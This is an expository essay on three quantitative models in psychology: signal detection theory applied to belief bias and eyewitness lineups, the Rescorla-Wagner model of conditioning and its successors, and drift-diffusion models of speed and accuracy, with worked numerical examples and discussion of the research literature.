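If d′ and c measure different things, an experimenter should be able to change one without changing the other. Making the tone louder should raise d′. Changing the payoffs, or how often a tone occurs, should change only c. Checking these predictions is a test of selective influence, and the theory does well on it in simple detection. *Detection and Discrimination of Environmental Change* illustrates this with an observer whose answers shift along a single ROC curve when the payoffs change but the signal doesn't.

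The theory also gives the best place for the criterion. If all correct answers are worth the same and all errors cost the same, the observer who wants to be right most often should set

c = ln[P(no signal) / P(signal)] / d′

When signals appear on 85% of trials and d′ is 2, the best criterion c is about −0.87. The observer should rely more on the base rate when the evidence is weaker.

People do shift their criterion in the right direction, but often not far enough. Dube, Rotello and Heit told one group that 85% of the logic problems they would judge had valid conclusions, and told another group that only 15% did. Both groups got the same problems, half of them valid. The first group called 79% of the valid and 67% of the invalid conclusions "valid", and the second group 55% and 31% (Rotello and Heit, 2014, *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*). Their criteria, c, were therefore about −0.6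 and 0.2. The task was hard, with a d′ of around 0.5, so someone who believed the instructions and wanted to be right should have set c to about −3.5 in the first group or 3.5 in the second, and given nearly the same answer every time.

The model does not fit these numbers exactly. The estimated d′ is about 0.37 in the first group and 0.62 in the second, though the instructions should not have changed how well people reasoned. The groups contained different people, which may explain the difference. The assumption that both distributions have the same spread may also be wrong.

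### Unequal variance in recognition memory

That assumption does fail in recognition memory, where people judge whether a word or face was on a list they studied. With equal spreads the ROC curve should be symmetrical, and in recognition memory it usually is not. The standard repair gives the studied items a wider distribution, perhaps because people attend to some of them more than others. If σ is the spread for studied items and the spread for new ones is 1, then

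z(H) = [μ + z(FA)] / σ

where μ is the difference between the averages. Suppose that μ = 2 and σ = 1.5. With the criterion at 2, the hit rate is 0.50, the false-alarm rate is 0.02 and the ordinary formula gives d′ = 2.0. If the same person moves her criterion to 0.5, the rates become 0.84 and 0.31 and d′ drops to 1.5. Her memory has not changed. To avoid this error, researchers estimate σ from a whole ROC curve and use a corrected measure called dₐ.

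The repair adds one free parameter, and the asymmetry it accounts for can be an artifact of pooling items that differ. Suppose that half the items have an average of 1, half have an average of 3, and every distribution has a spread of 1. A researcher who pools the items will estimate a spread of about 1.3. Pooling people of different ability has the same effect. In recognition memory, the asymmetry remains when the analysis allows for such differences, but it may not in other areas.

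### The belief-bias case

The premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" do not imply that "some addictive things are not cigarettes", because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. People still accept believable but invalid conclusions like this one about 70% of the time. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" keeps the logical form but makes the conclusion "some cigarettes are not addictive", and people accept unbelievable conclusions like that only about 10% of the time. Psychologists call this effect of believability *belief bias*.

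Evans, Barston and Pollard also found in 1983 that the gap between how often people accept valid and invalid arguments is larger when the conclusion is unbelievable. This became a standard result for theories of reasoning to explain. For about three decades, most researchers concluded from it that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. According to one theory, people accept believable conclusions without examining them and examine only the others. According to another, an unbelievable conclusion prompts people to look for counterexamples.

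In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that there was nothing here to explain. The table gives their response rates, as Rotello and Heit report them, and the measures calculated from each pair. The first two rows show the groups with the misleading base rates, who judged abstract problems.

| Condition | H | FA | H − FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, told 85% valid | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.62 |
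| Abstract, told 15% valid | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Believable conclusions | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable conclusions | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The traditional analysis compares H − FA, which is 0.25 for believable conclusions and 0.36 for unbelievable ones. Using H − FA to measure accuracy assumes that people of equal accuracy but different caution lie on a straight ROC line with a slope of 1. Dube and colleagues collected confidence ratings in three experiments and found bowed curves in all three. The believable and unbelievable conditions fell on a single curve. Dube and colleagues concluded that believability makes people more willing to say "valid" but does not change their ability to tell valid from invalid arguments.

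The abstract problems support them, since they contain nothing to believe or disbelieve. People who expected few valid arguments scored twice as high on the old measure as people who expected many. Chance differences between the groups may explain some of that gap, but a false statistic seems unlikely to have doubled anyone's ability to reason.

d′ shrinks the difference without removing it. The two belief conditions would lie on exactly the same curve if the evidence for valid arguments were about 1.2 times as spread out as the evidence for invalid ones. That agreement is worth little by itself, because the ratio was free to take whatever value made two points fit. The argument depends on the further points from the ratings.

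Rotello and Heit found a related error in brain imaging studies that compare problems where logic and belief agree with problems where they conflict. In the data above, people answer 77% of the first kind correctly and 54% of the second. Researchers had attributed such gaps to a conflict between belief and logic involving the right prefrontal cortex. Algebraically, though, the gap equals the difference between how often people call believable and unbelievable conclusions "valid". It therefore appears whenever people call believable conclusions "valid" more often, whatever people's accuracy.

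Rotello, Heit and Dubé extended the criticism to psychology more generally in 2015. Belief bias replicates very well, which made the problem worse. If the measure doesn't separate caution from accuracy, a larger sample makes the false difference more statistically significant, and each replication makes researchers more confident in it.

Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the ROC is straight when people simply answer "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most of this research. They reanalyzed the older data and found that a model with a few distinct mental states fits them significantly better than the signal detection model. They concluded that belief bias is more than a response bias.

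Others accepted the method and found that the result depends on the task. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley removed the criterion by showing two arguments at once and asking which one was valid. Belief had no effect in the first two experiments, but it did in the third, where people could see only one set of premises at a time. By contrast, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, again found that believability shifted the criterion but not sensitivity. They gave believable and unbelievable conclusions to different groups, so that nobody had to change criterion from one problem to the next.

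The best evidence so far is a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 993 participants, which modeled differences between people and between problems. On average, believability did not affect sensitivity, as Dube and colleagues had said. But the ROC curves were symmetrical, and the asymmetry reappeared for unbelievable conclusions when the analysts ignored individual differences. The simple d′ therefore seems good enough for this task, so researchers can reanalyze decades of yes/no data without collecting new confidence ratings.

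In one of the 22 studies, 182 people had taken a short test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer. Those who got at least one of its three questions right had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, the pattern the old theories predicted. Those who got none right had values of 0.49 and 0.55, respectively. The traditional account seems wrong about people in general but may be right about more reflective people, though this rests on a single sample.

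A change in c also can't show whether people lowered their standards or the arguments seemed stronger to them. If a believable conclusion makes every argument, valid or not, seem stronger by the same amount, both distributions move up while the criterion stays put. The hit and false-alarm rates are then exactly what they would be if the criterion had moved down instead. So even when the data show that belief didn't affect sensitivity, "response bias" may be the wrong name for its remaining effect.

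### Eyewitness lineups

A witness sees all the photographs at once in a simultaneous lineup and one at a time in a sequential lineup. Researchers long compared the two by the *diagnosticity ratio*, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. In a meta-analysis of 72 tests with 13,143 witnesses, the ratio was 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones. By 2013, about a third of American police precincts used the sequential method.

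The ratio has the same flaw as H − FA. An observer with a d′ of 2 has a ratio of about 2 when her false-alarm rate is 0.50, about 5 when it is 0.16, and about 22 when it is 0.023. Anything that makes witnesses more reluctant to choose will raise the ratio. Several large studies with 5,411 participants in total compared sequential and simultaneous lineups by their ROC curves. None found an advantage for the sequential lineup, and all found some evidence that the simultaneous one is better. The sequential lineup's reputation seems to come from its making witnesses more cautious.

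Critics of these studies, Gary Wells among them, object that a lineup gives witnesses three options rather than a yes/no choice. They can pick the suspect, pick one of the *fillers*, whom the police know to be innocent, or pick nobody. Lineup ROC curves usually count only choices of the suspect, so a procedure could look better because it steers mistaken witnesses toward the fillers, even if it doesn't help anyone remember a face. Defenders reply that the police need to know which procedure catches more guilty suspects for the same number of innocent ones, and that the curves show this regardless of how witnesses make their choices. Both points seem right, which makes the curves good evidence about which lineup to use but weaker evidence about memory.

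Police who use the better procedure still have to choose a point on its curve, and their choice depends on how many guilty suspects they are willing to miss to avoid accusing an innocent one. A department that likes the caution of sequential lineups could get similar caution from simultaneous lineups by disregarding witnesses who say they are unsure.

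## The Rescorla-Wagner model: learning from prediction error

The Rescorla-Wagner model describes how animals learn from trial to trial that one event predicts another, whereas signal detection theory describes a decision at a single moment. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the model in 1972. It grew out of research on Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal begins to respond to a *cue*, such as a tone, that comes before an *outcome*, such as food or a shock.

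### Kamin's blocking experiment

Early theories of conditioning assumed that an animal connects a cue with an outcome simply because the two occur together. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* presented experimental results that this assumption could not explain.

Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a noise or light came on and ended with a brief shock to the feet. A frightened rat stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear with a *suppression ratio*, the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and an equally long period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the cue made no difference, and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether.

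One group had 16 trials in which the noise came before the shock, then eight in which the noise and the light came on together before the shock. A control group had only the eight trials with both. Kamin then turned on the light alone. The control group was very afraid of it, with a ratio of about 0.05, while the other group was hardly afraid, with a ratio of about 0.45 (Seraganian, 2022, *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*).

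Both groups had experienced the light and the shock together eight times, so if pairing were enough, they should have feared the light equally. Kamin proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. The rats in the first group already expected a shock when they heard the noise, and this expectation *blocked* learning about the light.

### The equation

Rescorla and Wagner turned surprise into a quantity:

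ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the *associative strength* of a cue, or how strongly the cue makes the animal expect the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support. It is higher for a strong shock than for a weak one, and zero if no shock comes. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on the trial. The difference λ − ΣV is the *prediction error*, the gap between the outcome that occurred and the outcome the animal expected. The free parameters α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that set the speed of learning. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome.

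In earlier models the error also shrank with practice, but each cue had its own error, λ − V. In Kamin's experiment the light starts at V = 0 in both groups, so these models predict that both groups will learn equally about the light. Rescorla and Wagner's innovation was to subtract the summed V of all the cues present from λ, so that the cues share one error.

The table shows what happens when αβ is 0.5 for every cue and λ is 100.

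| Trial with the outcome | Strengths before | Prediction error | Change in each cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, first trial | A 0 | 100 | +50 |
| A alone, second trial | A 50 | 50 | +25 |
| A alone, third trial | A 75 | 25 | +12.5 |
| A and B, after three trials with A | A 87.5, B 0 | 12.5 | +6.25 |
| A and B, both new | A 0, B 0 | 100 | +50 |
| A and B, both fully trained | A 100, B 100 | −100 | −50 |

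After three trials alone, A has a strength of 87.5. When B joins it, only 12.5 is left to learn, and B gains half of that, 6.25. If A is new as well, B gains 50. In both cases the two strengths then add up to 100, so further trials with both cues change nothing and B stays far weaker in the blocked group.

Engineers had already used an equation of the same form, the delta rule, to train simple artificial networks. Some language models use the delta rule inside a component called linear attention.

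### Predictions that surprised people

The last row of the table shows *overexpectation*. Two cues that each predict one food pellet on their own should together predict two. If only one comes, both cues should lose strength, even though each is still followed by the same food as before.

Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, describes a test of this by Lattal and Nakajima. They taught rats that a light and two sounds each predicted a food pellet. They then presented the light and one of the sounds together, still followed by one pellet, without presenting the other sound. In the final test, the rats put their heads into the food tray much less often for the sound that had appeared with the light than for the other sound. This result confirms only the direction of a predicted effect, which Meehl considered weak evidence, but it is the opposite of what learning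 by pairing predicts.

The model also allows negative strengths. Suppose food follows A alone but never follows A and N together. With A at 100, a trial with both cues and no food has an error of −100, which pushes N below zero. If the two kinds of trial continue, A ends near 100 and N near −100. N is then a *conditioned inhibitor*, a cue that makes the animal expect no food when it would otherwise expect some. Pavlov had already observed such cues.

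Rescorla used an inhibitor to show that the same food can strengthen one cue and weaken another. He trained pigeons to expect immediate grain after two visual cues, A and B, but no grain when a noise, N, accompanied either one. He then delayed the grain to make it less effective, and gave it after B alone and after A together with N. If the delayed grain supports a strength of only 60 and each cue changes by half the error, the model gives B an error of −40, and B falls from 100 to 80. A and N add up to zero, so their error is +60 and A rises from 100 to 130. The pigeons responded less and less to B during this phase, and in the final test they pecked more at A than at B.

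### Where the model fails

By the 1990s psychologists had found many results that the model could not explain. Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) reviewed its successes and failures in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* and traced the failures to its assumptions. Three of the best-known failures involve different assumptions.

*Latent inhibition* is the finding that animals are slow to learn about a familiar cue. A rat that has heard a tone many times without consequence takes longer to learn that the tone now predicts a shock. In the model, the tone's associative strength starts at zero and nothing follows the tone, so the error is zero and the rat learns nothing from hearing it. The model fails to predict the delay because it assumes that α never changes.

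Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals pay more attention to a cue, raising its α, when it predicts the outcome better than the other cues present. Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed nearly the reverse, that a cue loses attention once the animal knows what follows it. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a program that simulates several models of conditioning, use a later version of this rule:

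new α = w|λ − ΣV| + (1 − w) × old α

Here w sets how much the latest surprise counts, and λ runs from 0 to 1. When a tone sounds and nothing follows, the error is zero. With w at 0.5, α halves with each presentation and falls to an eighth of its starting value after three, so later learning starts slowly.

Mackintosh's model predicts that animals will quickly learn something new about a cue that has reliably predicted food, while Pearce and Hall's model predicts that they will learn slowly. Fixman and colleagues note experimental support for both. Le Pelley combined the two models by multiplying their two kinds of attention, which covers more of the data but adds free parameters.

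Pearce and Hall's theory also explains blocking differently from Rescorla and Wagner's. In Pearce and Hall's model, an expected shock is as effective for learning as a surprising one, and blocking happens because the animal soon stops attending to the added cue. The animal should still learn normally on the first trial with the added cue, because the cue is new. Rescorla and Wagner's equation predicts blocking from that first trial. At least one experiment found blocking after a single trial with both cues, though other results favor the rival models.

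The model also wrongly predicts the *extinction of inhibitors*. If an inhibitor with a strength of −100 appears alone and nothing follows, the error is 0 − (−100) = +100, so its strength should climb back toward zero. Experiments have found that the inhibitor keeps its power. The mistake seems to be treating "expect food" and "expect no food" as two ends of one scale. Pearce and Hall gave each cue a separate strength for each expectation. The "expect food" strength grows in proportion to λ, which is zero when nothing follows, so presenting an inhibitor alone leaves that strength unchanged.

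A different problem is *spontaneous recovery*. A dog that has stopped salivating to a cue, because food no longer follows it, often starts again after a rest. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the original learning is gone once V has fallen to zero, and nothing happens between trials that could restore it. Pavlov had suggested that the dog keeps the old learning and adds new learning to it. Two strengths can represent this, because the expectation of no food can grow while the expectation of food remains. But having two strengths does not explain why the old response returns with time.

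Rescorla himself found evidence against the shared error. If two equally noticeable cues share one error, they should change by the same amount. But in some of his experiments, when an inhibitor and a well-trained cue were presented together and followed by food, the inhibitor gained more. He wrote that it remained to be seen whether this would be "disastrous" for such models.

### Bringing in time

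The model treats a whole trial as one moment, so the order and timing of events within it make no difference. Wagner's later theory, SOP (1981), replaced the single error with a description of short-lived memories. Each event has a set of memory elements, which can be inactive, fully active or weakly active. A fully active cue gains strength while the outcome is also fully active, and becomes inhibitory while the outcome is only weakly active. A cue that already predicts food puts the food's elements straight into the weak state, from which they can't become fully active. When the food arrives, fewer elements are available for new learning, which produces blocking. An inhibitor presented alone activates no food elements, so it keeps its strength.

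Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto kept the error and computed it at every moment instead of once per trial. Their *temporal-difference learning* uses

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where δ is the error, r is the reward at this moment, V is the reward that the animal expects from here on, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that a light already predicts food, and that a tone now comes before the light, without any food. Animals often begin to respond to the tone as well. The Rescorla-Wagner model counts this as a trial on which food failed to come, so the tone should become an inhibitor. In temporal-difference learning, the arrival of the light is itself good news. With γ at 1, V(next) is 100 and V(now) is 0, so the error is +100 and the tone gains strength.

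### Dopamine

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkey neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped at about the time it was due.

Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in *Science* in 1997 that this is how δ behaves. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, unexpected juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, expected juice gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The Rescorla-Wagner model also gives positive, zero and negative errors in these cases, so the recordings support its central idea. They favor its successor, however, because the Rescorla-Wagner model doesn't explain why the response moves to the cue.

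Later experiments changed the dopamine signal directly. In a 2013 blocking experiment, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which blocking would otherwise have prevented. This is strong evidence that the signal can cause learning, which recordings alone can't show.

Prediction error is still the standard account of these brief dopamine signals, but it has a serious rival. Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine signals in mice are better explained by the animal looking back from a reward to find what caused it. Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that a temporal-difference model can explain much of this kind of evidence if it represents the time between trials properly. Their reply makes the theory harder to test, because its predictions now depend on how the animal divides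 up time, which researchers can't observe directly.

### Fifteen failures to find blocking

*The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 experiments with mice and rats, run in Leuven and Los Angeles to find a reliable blocking procedure for brain research. None produced a statistically significant blocking effect, including the last, which used 60 rats and followed a published procedure as closely as possible. The combined results were about eight times more probable if there was no blocking than if there was.

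Kamin's control rats had received 16 fewer shocks than the others. An animal that has had many shocks may react less to the next ones, which could explain part of the difference in fear. Maes and colleagues used a stricter comparison, giving the control group the same number of shocks after a different cue before training both groups with the compound.

They claimed that blocking is harder to produce than textbooks suggest, and that nobody knows which conditions it requires. They did not deny that blocking exists, and when they added 11 earlier results from their own experiments, the combined evidence favored it by more than 100 to 1.

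Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that theorists do know one of them. In ten of the 15 experiments, both cues in the compound were sounds. The original model assumes that each cue keeps its own strength and that the strengths add up. In several newer models, an animal can treat two similar cues as a new whole, so less of what it learned about A carries over to the pair. If only half of A's 87.5 carries over in the worked example, the added cue gains about 28 instead of 6.25, which is much closer to the control group's 50. In three of the other five experiments, even the control animals hardly responded to the added cue, so there was little responding for blocking to reduce. Soto thought the remaining two failures could be due to chance.

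In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered that many published experiments had found blocking with two sounds or two lights. The newer models predict no blocking at all only if the cues merge completely, and no rule determines in advance when they will. Two of the three models Soto simulated also predict weak responses to the added cue, but most of the animals responded strongly. This seems a good answer to the claim that theory predicted the failures, though Soto's explanation may still be right about some of them.

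Their statistical answer is less convincing. They calculated that if each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, the chance of all ten missing it was below 0.01%. But they based the 70% on the effect size in published studies. If researchers tended not to publish failures, as Maes and colleagues suspect, the true effect is smaller than the published one, and ten failures are less surprising.

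Seraganian added that Maes and colleagues averaged over as many as ten test presentations. Kamin had used only the first. No shock follows a test presentation, so fear fades in both groups over repeated tests, and the difference between them may shrink. *Competition and facilitation in compound conditioning* (Urcelay, 2018) reviews evidence that whether cues compete depends on their relative length, how reliably the outcome follows them and how soon it follows.

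Blocking may also have a cause outside this family of theories. Beckers, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Reasoning rats*, found that blocking depends on whether rats have reason to believe that the effects of two cues add up. This makes sense if the rats are working out causes. If a rat knows that two causes together produce no more than one alone, it can't conclude that an added cue does nothing just because the shock stays the same. The Rescorla-Wagner model simply assumes that the effects of cues add up.

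Unreliable blocking is less of a problem for the model than its textbook reputation suggests because, as Soto points out, conditioned inhibition, overexpectation and other cases of cue competition also support it. The dispute does weaken any claim that the model predicts *when* competition will occur, and the 15 failures are a good reason to check the other effects with equally strict controls.

### Stagnation or a useful approximation

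Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, give the Rescorla-Wagner model as an example of a theory that psychologists keep using because of its past successes, even though they know it is deficient. Rescorla himself called the model "demonstrably incorrect in many ways". Yet researchers cited it more than 330 times between 1981 and 1985 and more than 480 times between 1995 and 1999, according to Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning*.

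Researchers kept using the model, but the field did not stagnate, because they worked on the model's failures. They changed α to explain latent inhibition, separated two kinds of associative strength to explain inhibitors, and divided the trial into moments to explain timing. Many of the later models kept the shared prediction error because it explained so much. Researchers located failures and preserved earlier successes much better here than in work on risky shift or level of aspiration.

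The model is weaker at predicting exact numbers. Nobody can observe V, and the model assumes only that a higher V leads to more responding. Kamin's ratios of 0.45 and 0.05 can therefore test only the order of the worked example's 6.25 and 50, not the values themselves. Researchers also usually choose α and β anew for each experiment, so nobody has shown that these parameters carry over to new tasks. *Special Issue on Computational Models of Classical Conditioning* tried to change this by asking contributors to test their models on one agreed list of phenomena with fixed parameters.

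The model's many successors are another reason for doubt. Researchers have been much better at repairing the model than at ruling out the repairs that don't work. Maes and colleagues complain that whatever one associative theory predicts, another theory, or the same theory with different parameters, predicts something else.

The model still seems more fairly described as a useful approximation, as long as researchers use it where its assumptions roughly hold. It is a sensible first model for new, distinct cues over a short series of trials, but a poor one for familiar cues or for behavior after a long break. Many researchers now use its equation to model how people choose repeatedly between options that pay off at unknown rates. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that in one simple task of this kind, an ideal learner's estimates follow the Rescorla-Wagner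 rule exactly if the learning rate changes from trial to trial. Similarly, when someone keeps a running average of payoffs, the tenth payoff moves the average by a tenth of the error, and the hundredth by a hundredth. A fixed rate of 0.5 gives the latest payoff half the weight however many came before, which gives earlier payoffs too little weight if the payoff rates are stable but can be sensible if they keep changing.

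## Drift-diffusion models: decisions as accumulated evidence

Signal detection theory gives each trial a single amount of evidence, so it doesn't predict how long a decision takes. In *drift-diffusion models*, the decision maker adds up small, noisy pieces of evidence over time until the total reaches one of two thresholds, so the model predicts both what people choose and how long they take. Roger Ratcliff published the standard version in 1978 as a theory of memory, and researchers now apply it to many kinds of quick choices between two options.

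### Why speed and accuracy belong together

*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) describes two imaginary people, Mick, 73, and Justin, 22, who decide as fast as they can whether strings of letters are words. Justin is much quicker, but Mick is right slightly more often. Justin may be better at recognizing words, Mick may be more careful, or Mick may just be slower to press the button. Comparing their average times and error rates can't show which explanation is right, because people can usually gain accuracy by taking longer. Insects, rodents and primates all show this *speed-accuracy trade-off* (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*).

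Measuring only speed or only accuracy does not solve the problem. In tasks like the Stroop task, researchers sometimes measure how much a distraction slows people down and sometimes how many extra errors it causes, but the people who slow down the most don't generally make the most extra errors. This makes sense if people differ in both ability and caution. Low ability increases both the slowdown and the extra errors, while caution increases the slowdown but reduces the errors.

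### The equation and its parameters

The model describes how the evidence x changes from moment to moment:

dx = v dt + s dW

In a short time dt, the accumulated evidence x changes by v dt plus a random step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s√dt. The decision ends when x reaches a, for one answer, or 0, for the other. The response time is the time this takes plus a *non-decision time* for everything else, such as seeing the stimulus and pressing the button.

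| Parameter | What it stands for | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate, v | How good the evidence is for this person | A clearer stimulus, more ability |
| Boundary separation, a | How much evidence the person demands | Instructions to be fast or to be accurate |
| Starting point, x₀ | A preference before any evidence arrives | Payoffs, or how often each answer is right |
| Non-decision time | Perceiving the stimulus and making the movement | A button that is harder to reach |

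The drift rate corresponds roughly to d′ and the starting point to the criterion. Boundary separation has no counterpart in signal detection theory. The noise s only sets the scale, because multiplying v, a, x₀ and s by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. Some researchers fix s at 1 and others at 0.1, so a boundary separation of 0.1 in one article can mean the same as 1 in another.

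The statistician Abraham Wald had already worked out why adding up evidence to a threshold is a good idea. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and someone has to find out which. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, the person adds the logarithm of 1.5 for each head, subtracts it for each tail, and stops when the total reaches a fixed threshold in either direction. Stopping when one side leads by five gives odds of 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, so the person is right 88% of the time. This takes about 19 flips on average, while fixing the number of flips in advance takes about 35 for the same accuracy.

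The sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any rule with the same error rates. The diffusion model is a continuous version of this test when each piece of evidence is a log-likelihood ratio. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) uses this result to build a chess rating.

### Working through the trade-off

For a person who starts halfway between the boundaries, the probability of a correct answer is

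P = 1 / (1 + e^(−av/s²))

and the mean decision time is

T = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1. *Using Information Theory to Measure Psychophysical Performance* (2021) uses the second formula with a drift rate proportional to the strength of the stimulus. With that assumption, the first formula becomes a psychometric function, and the same parameters also predict how response times fall as the stimulus gets stronger.

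The table shows the results for s = 1, with times in seconds.

| Drift rate v | Boundary separation a | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |

With a drift rate of 1, doubling the boundary separation raises accuracy from 73% to 88% but more than triples the decision time. Someone with twice the drift rate reaches 88% with the original boundaries, in a quarter of the time needed with the wider ones. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether someone is careful or able.

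Accuracy and mean decision time together determine both a and v. The first formula gives av = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. A mean decision time of 0.76 then implies that a is twice v, so a = 2 and v = 1. Real response times also include non-decision time, so researchers need a third measurement, such as their variance.

Dutilh and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the accuracy formula. Twenty students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. When told to hurry, they were right on 75% of the hard trials and 85% of the easy ones. The log odds of these rates are 1.10 and 1.73, so the drift rate should be about 1.6 times as high for the easy dots. When told to be accurate, the students got 86% of the hard trials right. With the same ratio of drift rates, the model predicts 95% on the easy trials, which matches their actual score. The model also predicts that easier dots save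 more time when people are careful. The students answered easy trials 0.12 seconds faster than hard ones when careful, and 0.03 seconds faster when hurrying.

This check treats the average of 20 people's data as if it came from one person. The check would also succeed if hurrying lowered both drift rates by the same fraction, because accuracy depends only on the product av.

### Skewed times and the speed of errors

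Response times usually have a long right tail. In one block with accuracy instructions from the same experiment, the fastest tenth of responses took less than 0.51 seconds, half took less than 0.67 seconds, and the slowest tenth took more than 1.04 seconds. The model predicts this shape without any extra parameter, because most paths reach a boundary fairly directly while a few wander between the boundaries for a long time.

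The basic model predicts the timing of errors less well. With an unbiased start, every path to the wrong boundary has a mirror image that reaches the right one in the same time. The correct path is always more likely by the same factor, which is 7.4 when v = 1 and a = 2, so the model predicts that errors and correct answers take equally long. But Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) point out in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions* that errors are sometimes faster than correct answers, mainly when the task is easy and people hurry, and sometimes slower, mainly when the task is hard and people are careful.

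Ratcliff's original model could already produce slow errors because its drift rate varies from trial to trial. Suppose the boundary separation a is 2, and the drift rate v is 1 on half the trials and 2 on the other half. Most errors then come from the trials with the lower rate, which are also slower, so errors take 0.72 seconds on average and correct answers take 0.61. Ratcliff and Rouder also let the starting point vary, which produces fast errors. Suppose v is 1 on every trial, and half the trials start a quarter of the way up and half start three quarters of the way up. Most errors then come from trials that started near the wrong boundary, so errors take 0.46 seconds on average and correct answers take 0.65.

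Most other models of the time could predict fast errors or slow errors, but not both. A third addition, variation in non-decision time, completes the "full" seven-parameter model that *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* describes. Researchers added two of the seven parameters to explain the speed of errors, so a good fit to that speed is weaker evidence for the model than a good fit to the skew of response times.

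Another possible repair would shorten very long decisions. If a stimulus carries no information, the drift rate is zero and the mean decision time is a²/4. A person with a boundary separation of 2 would then spend one second on a guess, longer than the 0.76 seconds they spend on an informative stimulus. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* considers boundaries that move closer together over time, so that people settle for less evidence. Wald's proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that the quality of the evidence is known in advance.

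### Do speed instructions change only caution?

The table of parameters contains several predictions of selective influence. For instance, telling people to hurry should lower boundary separation and leave the other parameters unchanged. Voss, Rothermund and Voss tested four such predictions with squares made of green and orange pixels. Each manipulation changed the intended parameter, but asking for more caution also lengthened the estimated non-decision time. *Vision for the blind* (Smith and Lilburn, 2020) lists six other experiments in which telling people to hurry lowered the drift rate, which is supposed to reflect the quality of the evidence. People may try harder when accuracy matters, but the model doesn't predict that.

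To test how far researchers can trust such estimates, Dutilh and colleagues made 14 data sets from their dot experiment, each with two conditions. The conditions could differ in difficulty, caution, bias, any combination of these, or not at all. Seventeen teams of experts, who did not know what had changed, judged for each data set whether difficulty, caution, bias and non-decision time differed, and in which direction.

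No two teams used the same procedure. On average they got 71% of their 56 answers right, and the best team got 84%. Answering "no difference" every time would have scored 52%, because the experimenters never manipulated non-decision time and left many of the other factors unchanged. The two teams that judged from summary statistics without fitting a model did as well as the teams that used diffusion models, though those two teams relied on years of experience with such models.

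The mistakes depended partly on the model. When the instructions had changed caution, teams using diffusion models often reported a change in non-decision time as well. Teams using a rival model, the *linear ballistic accumulator*, tended to report a change in ease instead. Most teams also missed the bias in three data sets, but the problem there was probably the experiment, since the bias had no visible effect on behavior when people were trying to be accurate.

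If the scoring ignores non-decision time, one diffusion-model team reaches 93%, but Dutilh and colleagues chose this scoring after seeing the results. They also cite brain recordings that suggest hurrying shortens non-decision time. If so, many of the diffusion teams' inferences that were counted as errors were correct. Their average accuracy then rises to about 80%, and the average for teams using the rival model falls to 56%. Choosing between these scorings requires independent evidence of how speed instructions affect people.

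Smith and Lilburn attribute the effect of speed instructions on drift rates to the moving dots used as the stimulus. The visual system needs about 400 milliseconds to combine the dots into an impression of direction, compared with 100 milliseconds or less for a spot of light. The usual models assume that evidence arrives suddenly at full strength. When Smith and Lilburn let it build up gradually, their model fitted the same data better and gave more sensible parameters. This traces the failure to an auxiliary assumption about the stimulus, as Meehl wanted. It can't be the whole explanation, because speed instructions have also changed drift rates in memory tasks without moving dots.

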